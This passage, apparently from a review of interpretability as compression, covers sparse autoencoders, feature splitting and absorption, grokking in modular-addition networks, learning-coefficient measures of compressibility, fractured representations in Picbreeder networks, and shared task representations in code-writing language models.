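The receiver also needs the dictionary. At 7 bits per number, 25,000 directions of 768 numbers take about 134 million bits. If each token saves 3,971 bits, the total savings match the size of the dictionary after about 34,000 tokens. At equal fidelity this would take more tokens, but SAEs typically train on hundreds of millions, so the dictionary still adds few bits per token.

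The text itself is a much shorter description of GPT-2's activations. It takes at most 16 bits per token, and anyone who has the model can use it to reproduce the activations exactly. But it doesn't explain what the activations represent. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement called independent additivity, which means that people must be able to understand each feature separately and add up the explanations.

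"Interpretability as Compression" proposes choosing the sparse autoencoder (SAE) with the shortest description among those whose error stays within a fixed limit. This SAE is called the MDL-SAE, after minimum description length. In a test on images of handwritten digits, very sparse SAEs with large dictionaries learned features that looked like whole digits, and SAEs with many active features learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description fell between these extremes, and its features were strokes that several digits share.

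### Feature splitting and absorption

SAE training rewards sparsity because sparsity, unlike interpretability, is easy to measure. This can lead to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general feature with several specific ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving no feature for punctuation in general.

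Ayonrinde and colleagues explain when splitting features shortens a description. Suppose 10% of texts are in French and 10% are about law. An SAE can learn one feature for each property and activate both for French legal texts, or it can learn three features that are never active together: French but not legal, legal but not French, and French and legal. Both options give the same reconstruction. The table is for the case where each feature is either on or off and has its own code.

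| Texts that are both French and legal | Active features on average, two learned | Active features on average, three learned | Bits, two learned | Bits, three learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The third feature always makes the code sparser, but it makes the code shorter only if the two properties occur together often enough to justify a separate entry. Similarly, merging a pair of symbols shortens a code only if the pair occurs often enough.

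Feature absorption occurs when one property implies another. All birds are animals, so text about birds should activate both a feature for animals and one for birds. The SAE can use one activation instead of two by adding the animal direction to the bird feature and leaving the animal feature off. The animal feature then activates for other animals but not for birds. *C²R* (2026) attributes this to the sparsity penalty, which is larger when both features activate than when only the specific one does.

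A code could instead use the hierarchy by first encoding whether the text is about animals and, only if it is, whether they are birds. If half of all texts are about animals and half of those are about birds, this takes 1.5 bits on average, compared with 1.62 bits for separate features for birds and for other animals. But the hierarchical code activates 0.75 features on average instead of 0.5, so a penalty on active features favors the separate features.

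Researchers measure absorption with the first letters of words, because the right answer is known. In the procedure described in *Tree SAE* (2026), they find the SAE features that best detect a given letter, then count the words for which those features fail even though a linear probe detects the letter in the model's activations. A feature for words beginning with S might stay off for "snake" because a snake feature represents the first letter instead. Shi and colleagues report absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger and sparser dictionaries.

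Larger dictionaries reduce the error, but slowly. Shi and colleagues cite a formula fitted to SAEs for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, in which the unexplained share of the variance is 0.186 + 2.708 × D^(−0.317), where D is the number of features. By this formula, increasing the number of features from 16,000 to a million lowers the unexplained share from 31% to 22%, and it would stay above 18.6% however many features were added. That limit is an extrapolation and applies only to this kind of SAE.

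Even a dictionary of the right size may not contain the right features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial activations made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. Four types of SAE were given the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

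### Features in blocks

An SAE gives each feature a single direction, but some properties don't fit on a line, such as the angle of a curve in an image, which goes round in a circle. An SAE tends to represent the angle with many features, one for each small range of angles, which is another kind of splitting. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) groups directions into blocks. An active block shows that the property is present, and the position within the block shows its value.

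Stating which directions are active takes fewer bits when they are grouped into blocks. With G blocks of b directions each and k blocks active, it takes log₂ C(G, k) bits, where C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from G. An SAE with the same number of directions, and the same number active, needs log₂ C(Gb, kb) bits. For example, with 4,096 blocks of four directions and eight blocks active, the blocks take about 81 bits and the SAE about 330. Both also require sending 32 strengths.

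Larger blocks leave less of the activation unexplained, but they require more strengths per active block. Unlike the calculation for GPT-2, Fel and colleagues' total includes the bits needed to correct the reconstruction to a fixed error and a share of the bits needed to describe the dictionary. They set the error at 20% of the variance because the vision model they studied, DINOv3, still classified images well with errors of that size. Blocks of two to four directions gave the shortest descriptions, which were shorter than the SAE's at every dictionary size and level of sparsity tested. Blocks with 16 directions available used only about three on average.

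On artificial data containing known shapes such as circles and spheres, single blocks reproduced 93–97% of the variance of each shape, while single SAE features reproduced about 53%. In InceptionV1, an older vision model, one block covered all the curve orientations that had seemed to belong to separate detectors. Fel and colleagues also used blocks to control the image generator SDXL.

Shi and colleagues did not test language models, and they suggest that the figure of three dimensions may reflect the spatial nature of vision. Language models do contain at least some curved features, such as one they mention that represents a count of characters. But the best block size for text is unknown.

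### The condensation score on GPT-2

Whether to use single directions or blocks depends on the shape of the variable one is looking for. An informal experiment from 2026 reached a similar result using the condensation score, which is the number of bits one has to read to answer questions about a set of observations. The observations were the words at each position in a short text. The experimenter compared three ways of extracting features from GPT-2 small's activations at the last position: an SAE; principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most; and random directions as a control.

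The score requires concepts with definite values and scopes, so the experimenter turned each feature into an on/off variable, using the threshold that gave the best score. Each feature's scope was the set of positions with which it shared mutual information. Only the few most informative features counted. The baseline stored every word separately.

The first test used a small network and artificial data with seven known concepts, each on 15% of the time. The SAE got 86% of the way from the baseline to the best possible score, and its best threshold also made features active 15% of the time. PCA and random directions did much worse. The SAE also scored highest on 50,000 eight-word openings of children's stories, followed by PCA, in both GPT-2 and a small transformer. The SAE's top feature responded to the phrase "once upon a time there was a", which gives information about all eight positions.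 PCA's top feature responded to whether the last word was a grammatical word.

PCA did best by a wide margin in a third test. Each text had five random words followed by a repeat of the first, so a model that recognises the repeat can predict that the second word comes next. GPT-2 predicted the second word 75% of the time. The first and last positions share the identity of the repeated word, which was chosen from 50 words and so carries log₂ 50, or about 5.6, bits of information. Each method could use four on/off features. The SAE's features each picked out roughly one word, such as "gym" or "pen", and four of them provide about 0.56 bits. PCA's features were each on for about a fifth of the words, and four of them can provide up to 2.9 bits. PCA's lead shrank when the experimenter reduced the vocabulary from 50 words to 8.

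With 50 features, the SAE might have covered every word, but it would have split one variable into 50 features with the same scope, and anyone who wanted to know the word would have to read all of them.

In three other tests, no method differed from the baseline by more than about 0.1 bits. One used random 12-token passages from the web. Another used sentence templates with independently filled slots, so there was no shared information to find. The last used sums of two-digit numbers, which GPT-2 can't calculate. The web result means that a random passage has few shared concepts that belong to fixed positions, such as the third word, not that ordinary text lacks shared concepts.

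The experimenter made about a dozen choices in setting up the test, some of them arbitrary, and trusts the ranking of the methods more than any single number. Turning features into on/off variables discards much of their information. Nobody knows whether the ranking would hold for longer texts.

The experiment also didn't test the main claim of condensation theory, that two good sets of latents must largely agree. One could test this by training two SAEs from different random starting values and comparing the concepts they find. Korznikov and colleagues list sensitivity to starting values among the known weaknesses of SAEs, so agreement between the two isn't guaranteed.

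### Description, use and human concepts

A feature can shorten a description of the activations even if the model doesn't use it, and a feature that meets both conditions may still not match a human concept. To find out whether common tests support any of these claims about a feature, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that were restricted in what they could learn. In the most successful restricted version, each feature's direction had to stay close to a random starting direction, while the rest of the SAE trained normally. The tests used activations from the 2-billion-parameter version of the language model Gemma 2.

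| Test | What it bears on | Ordinary SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | Description | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Changing one fact but not others | Use by the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Predicting when a feature is active from its description in words | Human concept | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a named concept with one feature | Human concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Korznikov and colleagues tried to change a fact by replacing some of the feature strengths for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The edit succeeded if the model's output then placed Paris in Japan but still had Parisians speaking French.

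The directions described as "close to random" could still turn by up to 37°, which in a space with thousands of dimensions allows a substantial overlap of 0.6 with almost any target. When the directions were fixed, the explained variance fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to about 0.6, so learning the directions matters for both. But fixed directions detected named concepts about as well as learned ones, perhaps because a few of 74,000 features will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment on SAEs.

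Other evidence suggests that models use some features. Peng and colleagues mention a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that researchers at Anthropic strengthened to make a chatbot bring up the bridge in every answer. Shi and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-2 has to identify who receives an object in a sentence. Editing activations with an ordinary SAE's features controlled the model's answer much better than editing them with fixed random directions. Edits to activations can also transfer a whole programming task.

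However, how much a direction contributes to the description is a poor indicator of how much the model uses it. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE that used 593 features to represent the direction with the highest variance, although changing that direction had no effect on the output beyond the first token. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two features for the same direction.

Directions that account for little of the variance in activations can also have a large effect on a model's output. Gurnee and colleagues built directions from how strongly small changes in the activations affect the words a model produces. These directions accounted for only 6–7% of the variance in the vectors for concepts. Swapping this part of the vectors between two concepts put the second concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%. The models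 were proprietary, and Shi and colleagues found no independent replication.

Whether features match human concepts depends partly on who chooses the concept. Peng and colleagues review a study of 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features did no better than those that used the activations directly. This is expected because an SAE computes its features from the activations and can't add information to them. When researchers wanted a model to write about a given concept, asking it to worked better than strengthening an SAE feature. After such results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave SAEs a lower priority.

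Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are more useful when nobody knows the relevant concept in advance. For example, researchers have used them to search thousands of news headlines for properties that predict how many readers click. A linear probe can't do this, because someone has to choose the concept before training it. Some properties the search finds may match clicks only by coincidence, so researchers need to test them on headlines they didn't use in the search.

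## A rule learned in a network's weights

A network can have features in its activations and also a rule in its weights that applies to every input. Researchers have studied such a rule closely in networks that learn addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with hours numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 100 + 50 gives 37, because 150 is one full turn of 113 plus 37.

There are 113 × 113, or 12,769, pairs of numbers to add. Each answer takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8, bits, so a full table of answers takes about 87,000 bits. Almost half the table is redundant because a + b equals b + a, and the rule `(a+b)%113`, written here in Python, replaces all of it.

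| What one stores | Approximate length in bits |
|---|---|
| One line of Python, at 8 bits per character | 72 |
| The answers to 30% of the pairs | 26,000 |
| The full table | 87,000 |
| A small transformer's 227,000 weights, at 32 bits each | 7,250,000 |

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs. The last row is for this transformer. By this count it is 83 times as long as the table, but it learned a rule that gave the right answer for almost all the pairs left out of its training.

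### Addition as rotation

Nanda and colleagues worked out the rule from the network's weights and activations:

1. The network places each number n on several circles. On a circle with frequency k, the angle is wn, where w = 2πk/113. The number's vector contains the sine and cosine of this angle.
2. Attention and the feed-forward network combine the angles of a and b with the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
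3. For every possible answer c, the output weights calculate cos(w(a + b − c)). This equals 1 if c is the right answer and is lower for every other c.
4. The network adds up the scores from all its circles and chooses the answer with the highest total.

With perfect precision, one circle would be enough. But the best wrong answer would score 0.998 against 1 for the right one, so a small error could make the wrong answer score higher. The network used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the best wrong answer only about 2.6.

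To check this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the network's loss, while removing everything except the five frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. They also removed ten directions from the feed-forward activations, one for the sine and one for the cosine at each frequency. This raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from random guessing.

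### Grokking

The network soon answered all its training sums correctly, but its accuracy on other sums stayed low. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, that accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump from memorising to generalising "grokking", which Power and colleagues first reported in 2022.

Nanda and colleagues found that the change inside the network was more gradual. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. The rotation circuit formed between passes 1,400 and 9,400, although the loss on new sums hardly moved. The jump in accuracy came over the next few thousand passes, as the network shed its memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which replicated the result, describes the memorised answers as noise that had hampered the general algorithm.

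Weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every training step, seems to have driven the change. The networks did not grok without it or a similar penalty. Weight decay resembles a penalty on description length. In a code designed for weights that follow a bell curve around zero, the number of bits for a weight w grows with w², which weight decay also reduces. The circuit produced the answers with smaller weights than memorisation required, so the penalty favoured it.

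With enough training sums, performance on training and unseen sums improved together, and there was no late jump. This fits the two-part code, because memorising takes about 6.8 more bits for each additional training sum, while the length of the rule stays the same.

### Whether different networks learn one algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a common algorithm behind the circuits that different networks learn, but the earlier results it reviews are mixed. One group extended the rotation method to other operations, such as combining permutations, and hoped it would unify them. Others found that changing the training settings could produce qualitatively different mechanisms even for addition. Networks without attention used every available frequency (56 for a modulus of 113), whereas transformers used far fewer.

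Whether two networks have learned the same rule depends partly on how much detail the description leaves out. "Add the angles" may describe both a network with 5 frequencies and one with 56, but a list of their frequencies would show the difference between them.

Apparent differences can also come from the method of analysis. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that in networks trained to multiply modulo 113, multiplication looks as simple as addition once the numbers are reordered. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, so multiplying two numbers amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, or 243, which is 17 modulo 113. With the numbers arranged by exponent, the researchers found a few clear frequencies and a circuit that reduces multiplication to addition. Before the reordering, the networks seemed to use a mixture of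 all frequencies, which suggested a less orderly algorithm than the one for addition.

### The length of the rule in the weights

Counting parameters overstates the length of the rule because many different settings of the weights give exactly the same answers. For example, the 512 neurons in the feed-forward layer can be reordered without changing any answer, but specifying their order takes about 3,900 bits. Many weights also need only a few bits of precision.

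If you already have a program for the rotation method, specifying which 5 of the 56 frequencies to use takes only about 22 bits. But the network has no built-in sine function, so its weights must store the values. Each of the 113 numbers needs a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, which makes 1,130 values, or about 9,000 bits at 8 bits each. Storing them once for the inputs and once for the outputs takes about 18,000 bits, a fifth of the full table. This rough estimate omits the weights that combine the two inputs, so it doesn't prove that the whole circuit is shorter than the table, but it does explain why the rule is so much longer in a network than in Python, which has addition built in.

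A more general method measures how precisely one has to state the weights. Suppose a weight can be anywhere between −1 and 1, and any value within one interval of width 0.25 works. The range holds eight such intervals, so picking one out takes 3 bits. For many weights together, the number of bits is log₂ of the ratio of the volume of all possible settings to the volume of those that work well enough.

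Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, describes how the volume of acceptable weight settings shrinks as the allowed error ε gets smaller. If two weights both matter, the acceptable settings typically form an ellipse with an area proportional to ε, so specifying one takes 2 more bits when ε is four times smaller. If only one of the weights matters, the acceptable settings form a strip with a width proportional to √ε, and the same change in ε adds only 1 bit.

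In general, the volume is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. λ is 1 for the ellipse and ½ for the strip. If all d weights of a model matter independently, λ is d/2, so it can be calculated from the parameter count. In neural networks, d/2 is usually much too high an estimate of λ, because so many changes to the weights don't affect the output.

Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) prove in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* that, for n data points, some two-part code is only about λ log₂ n bits longer than the best code for someone who already knows the true probabilities. Each doubling of the data adds about λ bits to this difference. The proof assumes that the data points are independent and that some setting of the weights gives exactly the true probabilities. Both assumptions are idealisations for a language model.

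### How far trained models can be compressed

Urdshals and colleagues tested the connection on Pythia, a family of open language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and saved copies from many stages of training. For each copy, the researchers estimated λ by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rose. They then rounded the weights more and more coarsely until the loss rose by 0.5, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about 39%.

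Copies with a higher λ needed finer rounding. Within each model, a straight line fitted this relationship closely (R² of at least 0.98) over a range of training stages, though the researchers left some points out of the fits. Other limits on the loss gave similar curves.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both quantities generally rise during training, and any two such quantities will correlate. Plotting the rounding limit against the number of training steps gives similar curves. The paper is also unclear about which quantity is linear. Its theory predicts a straight line for the number of bits per weight, but its results describe a straight line for the number of values each weight can take, which grows exponentially with the number of bits.

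Other ways of compressing the models gave less regular results:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Replacing weight matrices with products of smaller ones | Copies with a higher λ were mostly harder to compress, but the trend levelled off late in training for the largest model |
| Adding noise in proportion to each weight | Copies with a higher λ mostly tolerated less noise, as expected |
| Adding equal noise to all weights | No simple pattern, probably because the size of the weights changed during training |
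| Removing attention heads and retraining | Curves too uneven to compare with λ |

Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, and the estimates change with the sampling method's settings. Urdshals and colleagues treat the results partly as a check on those estimates.

### Short solutions that training misses

λ measures how precisely one must state the weights, but the acceptable weights could still contain a pattern that a better code would exploit. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, asked whether a description length for a transformer's weights could reward every kind of regularity. Kolmogorov complexity does this for programs, so they constructed transformers that run programs. Some of the weights hold the program and the rest act as its interpreter. As with Kolmogorov complexity, the interpreter adds only a constant to the program's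 length.

A proof based on this construction shows that suitable codes exist for transformers. As the transformer gets more layers and a longer context, the shortest description approaches the best that any two-part code can achieve, apart from a constant. The guarantee covers only the shortest description, which training may not find.

They also designed a version that ordinary training methods can use, in which weights take fewer bits if they cluster around a few shared values. They tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. A model that has learned the rule should also work on sequences longer than those it was trained on.

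| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Accuracy in training | Accuracy on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Prediction only | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Description length | 2,800,000 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Built by hand | Description length | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The hand-built solution is about 3,200 times shorter than the one training found from random weights, and it is the only one that generalises. The objective therefore ranks the solutions correctly, but training gets stuck before reaching the shorter one. In a simpler network, Shaw and colleagues found a possible reason. The code's expected weights had merged into a single broad cluster instead of several narrow ones, so it gave little reward for reusing exact values.

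Parity is only one task, and the modular addition network learned a rule with just ordinary weight decay. Neither result shows how often large models learn short solutions.

### The same regularity in several pieces

A network can also give the right output for every input even if it doesn't store each regularity just once. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) showed this with images from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A separate small network draws each picture by turning a pixel's coordinates into a colour. Since its inputs are positions, researchers can also draw each neuron's activations as a picture.

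Kumar and colleagues took the evolved network that draws a roughly symmetrical skull, the product of many rounds of breeding, and converted it to a standard layered design. They then trained a second network of that design, starting from random weights, to copy the skull. They used gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights in small steps. The two outputs look identical. In the evolved network, the left and right sides match from an early layer onwards, and later neurons build on this symmetry. The trained network's neurons show irregular patches, and the two sides match only in the final output.

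The paper calls this a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network produce the two sides, and entangled because changing one property also disturbs others. The ideal is a unified factored representation, in which the network stores each regularity once and keeps independent properties separate. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could make the skull wink or open its mouth, while such changes in the trained network only distorted the picture. Networks for a butterfly and an apple gave similar results. In the evolved apple network, changing one weight swung the stem from side to side.

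Storing the two sides of the skull separately is a failure of compression, since one description could serve both. But a network doesn't necessarily need to separate the mouth from the eyes to compress the picture well. Kumar and colleagues point out that the shortest network for one skull might have no weight that opens the mouth, because the picture never shows it opening. Such a weight, like the divisions between Parnas's modules, is useful only for later changes.

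The modular addition circuit repeats its method at five frequencies, but it uses all five for every sum, so it isn't fractured in this sense. Kumar and colleagues suggest that grokking might sometimes repair a fractured representation, though they note that grokking depends on the right amount of data and weight decay.

They think large language models may have the same problem. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese in all three attempts. It could have separate mechanisms for different objects, or a single unreliable mechanism that fails on some words. GPT-4 gets such sums right, but it could be using one mechanism or several that together cover more objects.

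### Replies and limits

The trained networks might contain unified features that single neurons don't reveal. Kumar and colleagues looked for such features with principal component analysis, changed the weights in random directions, and tested networks that used only the common ReLU function. The disorder remained in every case. These checks make hidden order less likely, but the multiplication networks show that a circuit can look disorderly until someone finds the right way to describe it.

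The design of the network also matters. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the evolved network's special wiring, reset the other weights and trained them by gradient descent. Some of the resulting neurons were symmetrical. The researchers got similar results by repeatedly removing neurons that closely resembled others in the same layer and retraining the rest, which in one case reduced 5,477 weights to 343. Three standard pruning methods that left the same number of weights did not produce this structure. The number of layers also had to suit the picture.

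Do and colleagues scored each network by changing one weight at a time and asking an AI model whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the share of weights that pass. The three standard methods scored 0 on all three pictures, while the new method scored at least 0.05 and scored higher with better training algorithms. However, a weight that barely affects the picture also passes, so the score doesn't show that a weight controls something meaningful, such as the mouth.

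It is also unclear which part of Picbreeder produced the orderly networks. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced the human users with AI models that can judge images. The resulting skull network was less fractured than the one trained by gradient descent, but it had no neat controls for the mouth or eyes. The skull it drew was also cruder, and the networks differed in how their structure developed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of human choices.

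Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether the difference matters for later learning. One of their examples is the function y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. A network can store the symmetry once as

y = k × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)).

Changing k changes the slope on both sides. The researchers repeatedly trained networks on only the right side, first towards a new slope and then back to the old one. Networks built by hand to be unified kept the left side much better than networks trained from scratch. The Picbreeder networks had a similar advantage. But even a unified network lost its symmetry if the new slope was too different from the old one.

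The experiment mainly tests for entanglement. A network with a separate weight for each side would be fractured, but training on the right would never change the weight for the left, so the network would forget nothing. It would apply the new slope only on the right.

*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes a picture from one of these small networks as a metaphor for everything a much larger network can output. The comparison leaves out a lot. Each small network learns a single picture, which in these tests came from the evolved network it was being compared with, while a language model has a different design and sees the same regularity in many contexts. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network to draw two, four or eight skulls, to test whether more examples would lead it to store their symmetry once.

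## Function, programming language and strategy inside models that write code

GPT-3's mistakes with chickens and pencils couldn't show whether the model had one mechanism for addition or several. Programming allows a better test because people can write the same computation in many languages and check each program by running it. A model that can write code to add up the digits of a number in ten languages might have ten separate routines, or it might represent the computation once and combine it with information about each language. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) looked for a shared representation by editing models' internal states.

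### A task as a sum of parts

Christensen and colleagues describe a programming task by three choices: the function f, meaning what the program computes; the language λ; and the strategy s, such as a loop or recursion, in which a program calls itself. They propose that the model's internal state Z for a task is roughly a sum with one part for each choice:

Z(f, λ, s) ≈ Z₀ + Z_F(f) + Z_L(λ) + Z_S(s),

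where Z₀ is whatever all tasks have in common. With 31 functions, ten languages and two strategies there are 620 possible tasks, but the sum needs only 43 parts and Z₀.

The digit sum of 234 is 9 and its digit product is 24. If the hypothesis is right, subtracting a model's state for "digit sum in Java" from its state for "digit product in Java" cancels everything the two tasks share, including the part for Java, and leaves Z_F(product) − Z_F(sum). Ruby or Rust should give the same difference. Adding this difference to the state for "digit sum in Python" should then make the model write a digit product program in Python. If the model represented each pairing of function and language separately, there would be no reason to expect a difference measured in Java to work in Python.

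Neuroscientists use a similar test to define an abstract representation. *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks* (Johnston and Fusi, 2023) illustrates it with berries that vary in colour and shape. The table shows two ways neurons could represent four berries.

| Berry | Two neurons | Four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Blue, round | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
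| Red, round | 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Blue, long | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| Red, long | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

With two neurons, going from blue to red always adds 1 to the first number, so an animal that learns to tell red from blue using only round berries can apply the same rule to long ones. With four neurons, a rule learned from round berries depends on the first two neurons, which are both silent for long berries, so it doesn't work for them. Neither representation loses any information, and an animal trained on all four berries could read the colour from either. Johnston and Fusi call only the first one abstract, because a rule learned in one context transfers to another.

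Researchers had edited language models in this way before. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2024), Todd and colleagues found that when a prompt gives examples of a task, such as several words paired with their opposites, and then a new word, the output of certain attention heads (units that each carry out their own attention step) represents the task. Adding this representation, called a function vector, to the activations for another prompt can make the model perform the task there. According to Christensen and colleagues, function vectors could be combined only to a limited extent, and later work found that models use largely different mechanisms for written instructions and examples of the same task.

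### Finding where a model keeps the task

A model writing a program can attend to the task description before every token, so it needn't store the whole task in any one place. To create a place to look for the task, Christensen and colleagues put the same closing instructions, called the suffix, after every task description. They let the model process the entire prompt, then blocked its attention to the description, so it could write the program using only what it had already passed on to the suffix.

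The screening covered 26 models on 31 tasks in ten languages, or 310 combinations of task and language. The tasks ranged from digit sums to problems in number theory and included three invented procedures, so that memorised solutions wouldn't be enough. A program passed if it gave the right output for six inputs.

The best coding models still solved many of the tasks without the description, while weaker, mostly older models lost more of their ability. Christensen and colleagues compare the surviving state to the output of a compiler. Coding skill may not be the only reason some models did better. The best performers also tended to have designs that restrict attention to nearby tokens in some layers, or replace it with a running memory, which forces a model to carry information forward. Training to follow instructions may matter too, since versions of the models without this training did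 substantially worse when they couldn't see the description.

The suffix can hold only a limited amount of information. When Christensen and colleagues added up to ten further instructions to a digit sum task, the model needed a longer suffix to retain them. The model was less likely to retain instructions that had little to do with the computation, though it followed all the instructions if it could reread the description.

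### Transport, installation and composition

Christensen and colleagues then edited the suffix state in three ways. In each example in the table, the goal is a Java program that computes a digit product.

| Test | What the prompt specifies | What the edit adds |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | Digit sum, in Java | Digit product minus digit sum |
| Installation | Java, but no function | Digit product minus an unspecified function |
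| Composition | Neither | The installation edit for digit product and a similar one for Java |

The function edits are averages over languages other than Java, and the language edit is an average over other functions. For comparison, the researchers also calculated edits from the target language itself.

They used the three models that did best in the screen: two versions of Google's Gemma 4, with 31 and 26 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. They added RWKV-7, a recurrent network that has no attention and keeps all its memory in a fixed-size state. As a control, they used a Pythia model, which had little training on code. No test prompt had Python as the target, because the models write Python by default and could have passed without any edit.

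In the four main models, edits calculated from other programming languages generally worked almost as well as those from the target language. Combining a function with a language also worked well, but adding a strategy was much harder. Pythia showed no such effects, so the edits don't work on every language model. However, a model that rarely writes correct programs would fail these tests regardless of how it represented programs.

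The tests covered only four functions: the sum of a number's digits, their product, the sum of their squares and the number of even digits. With nine target languages, this gives 36 trials for each test, or 72 when strategy is included. Christensen and colleagues chose the functions from tasks the models could solve without the description. All four go through the digits of a number and combine them, and functions that differ more, such as a graph search and a digit sum, might be harder to exchange.

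The prompts also used identical wording for each task. When the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, most edits still worked, but less often. In another model, Mistral-Small-3.2, edits to the suffix mostly failed. The model followed the description instead of the edit when the description was visible. It wrote much worse code when the description was hidden. Mistral may still have shared representations somewhere other than the suffix.

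Christensen and colleagues also tested changes that apply to a whole family of functions. For example, squaring the digit sum of 234 gives 81, while squaring the digits before adding them gives 29. They measured four such changes on some functions and applied them to others, with a different language and wording each time.

| Model | Correct programs, out of 160 |
|---|---|
| RWKV-7 | 111 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 88 |
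| Gemma 4, 26B | 71 |
| Gemma 4, 31B | 48 |

Random edits and edits for the wrong change never produced the target program. In 48 of RWKV-7's 49 failures, the program visibly included the intended change but applied it incorrectly, so the edit still had an effect.

The sum of parts seems to be a good approximation only for some differences. When the researchers moved Gemma's state gradually from one function to another, the output switched abruptly between the two programs, and invalid programs were more common near the switch. The squaring edit likewise worked only at intermediate strengths.

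### Why a network might separate the parts

The additive hypothesis comes from work on networks that predict several hidden processes at once. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five random processes side by side and combined their outputs into a single token, a number from 0 to 431. The transformer received only these numbers, with no indication that there were five processes.

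Tracking what the past reveals about each hidden process helps a network predict the next token. Each of the five processes has three states, and tracking one process takes two numbers. A network can track the five separately with 5 × 2 = 10 numbers, or track every combination of their states with 3⁵ − 1 = 242.

Tracking the processes separately loses no information if they remain independent given the tokens seen so far, but a token can make them dependent. Suppose there are two independent hidden bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a token that reports both correctly half the time and otherwise reports a random pair. After the report "1, 1", the probability that both bits are 1 is 0.625. Each bit has a 0.75 probability of being 1, and multiplying these gives only 0.5625. The product is too low because the token either reports both bits correctly or picks both at random, which makes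 the bits correlated, and two separate probabilities can't represent that correlation.

When the five processes were independent, 11 dimensions explained 95% of the variance in the transformer's activations. Tracking every combination would have taken 135 dimensions to explain as much. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for that, but larger networks with 480 gave similar results.

Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that tracking the parts separately loses information, as in the example with two bits. The networks' representations still shrank to about ten dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. When the noise was heavy, the representations later expanded and the predictions improved. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers have a bias towards separating the parts. Weight decay seems to have caused grokking, but it can't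 be the cause here because they trained the networks without it. One possible reason for the bias is that the separate processes explain most of what is predictable, so the networks learn them before the finer dependencies between them. The networks were small and the data artificial, so it is unclear how strong the bias is in large language models.

### A mechanism shared by many sources

In that experiment, all five processes ran at once. Internet text comes from many sources, but usually only one is active in a given document. Ray, Riechers and Shai, in *the geometry of nonergodic composition*, compare this to someone who secretly picks one of two biased coins and keeps flipping it. An observer has to work out which coin it is to predict the flips well. If a source has hidden states, the observer also has to track those. Ray and colleagues trained a transformer on two such sources and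 could read beliefs about both the active source and its hidden state from the activations. The part of the activations that represented a source grew and shrank with that source's probability.

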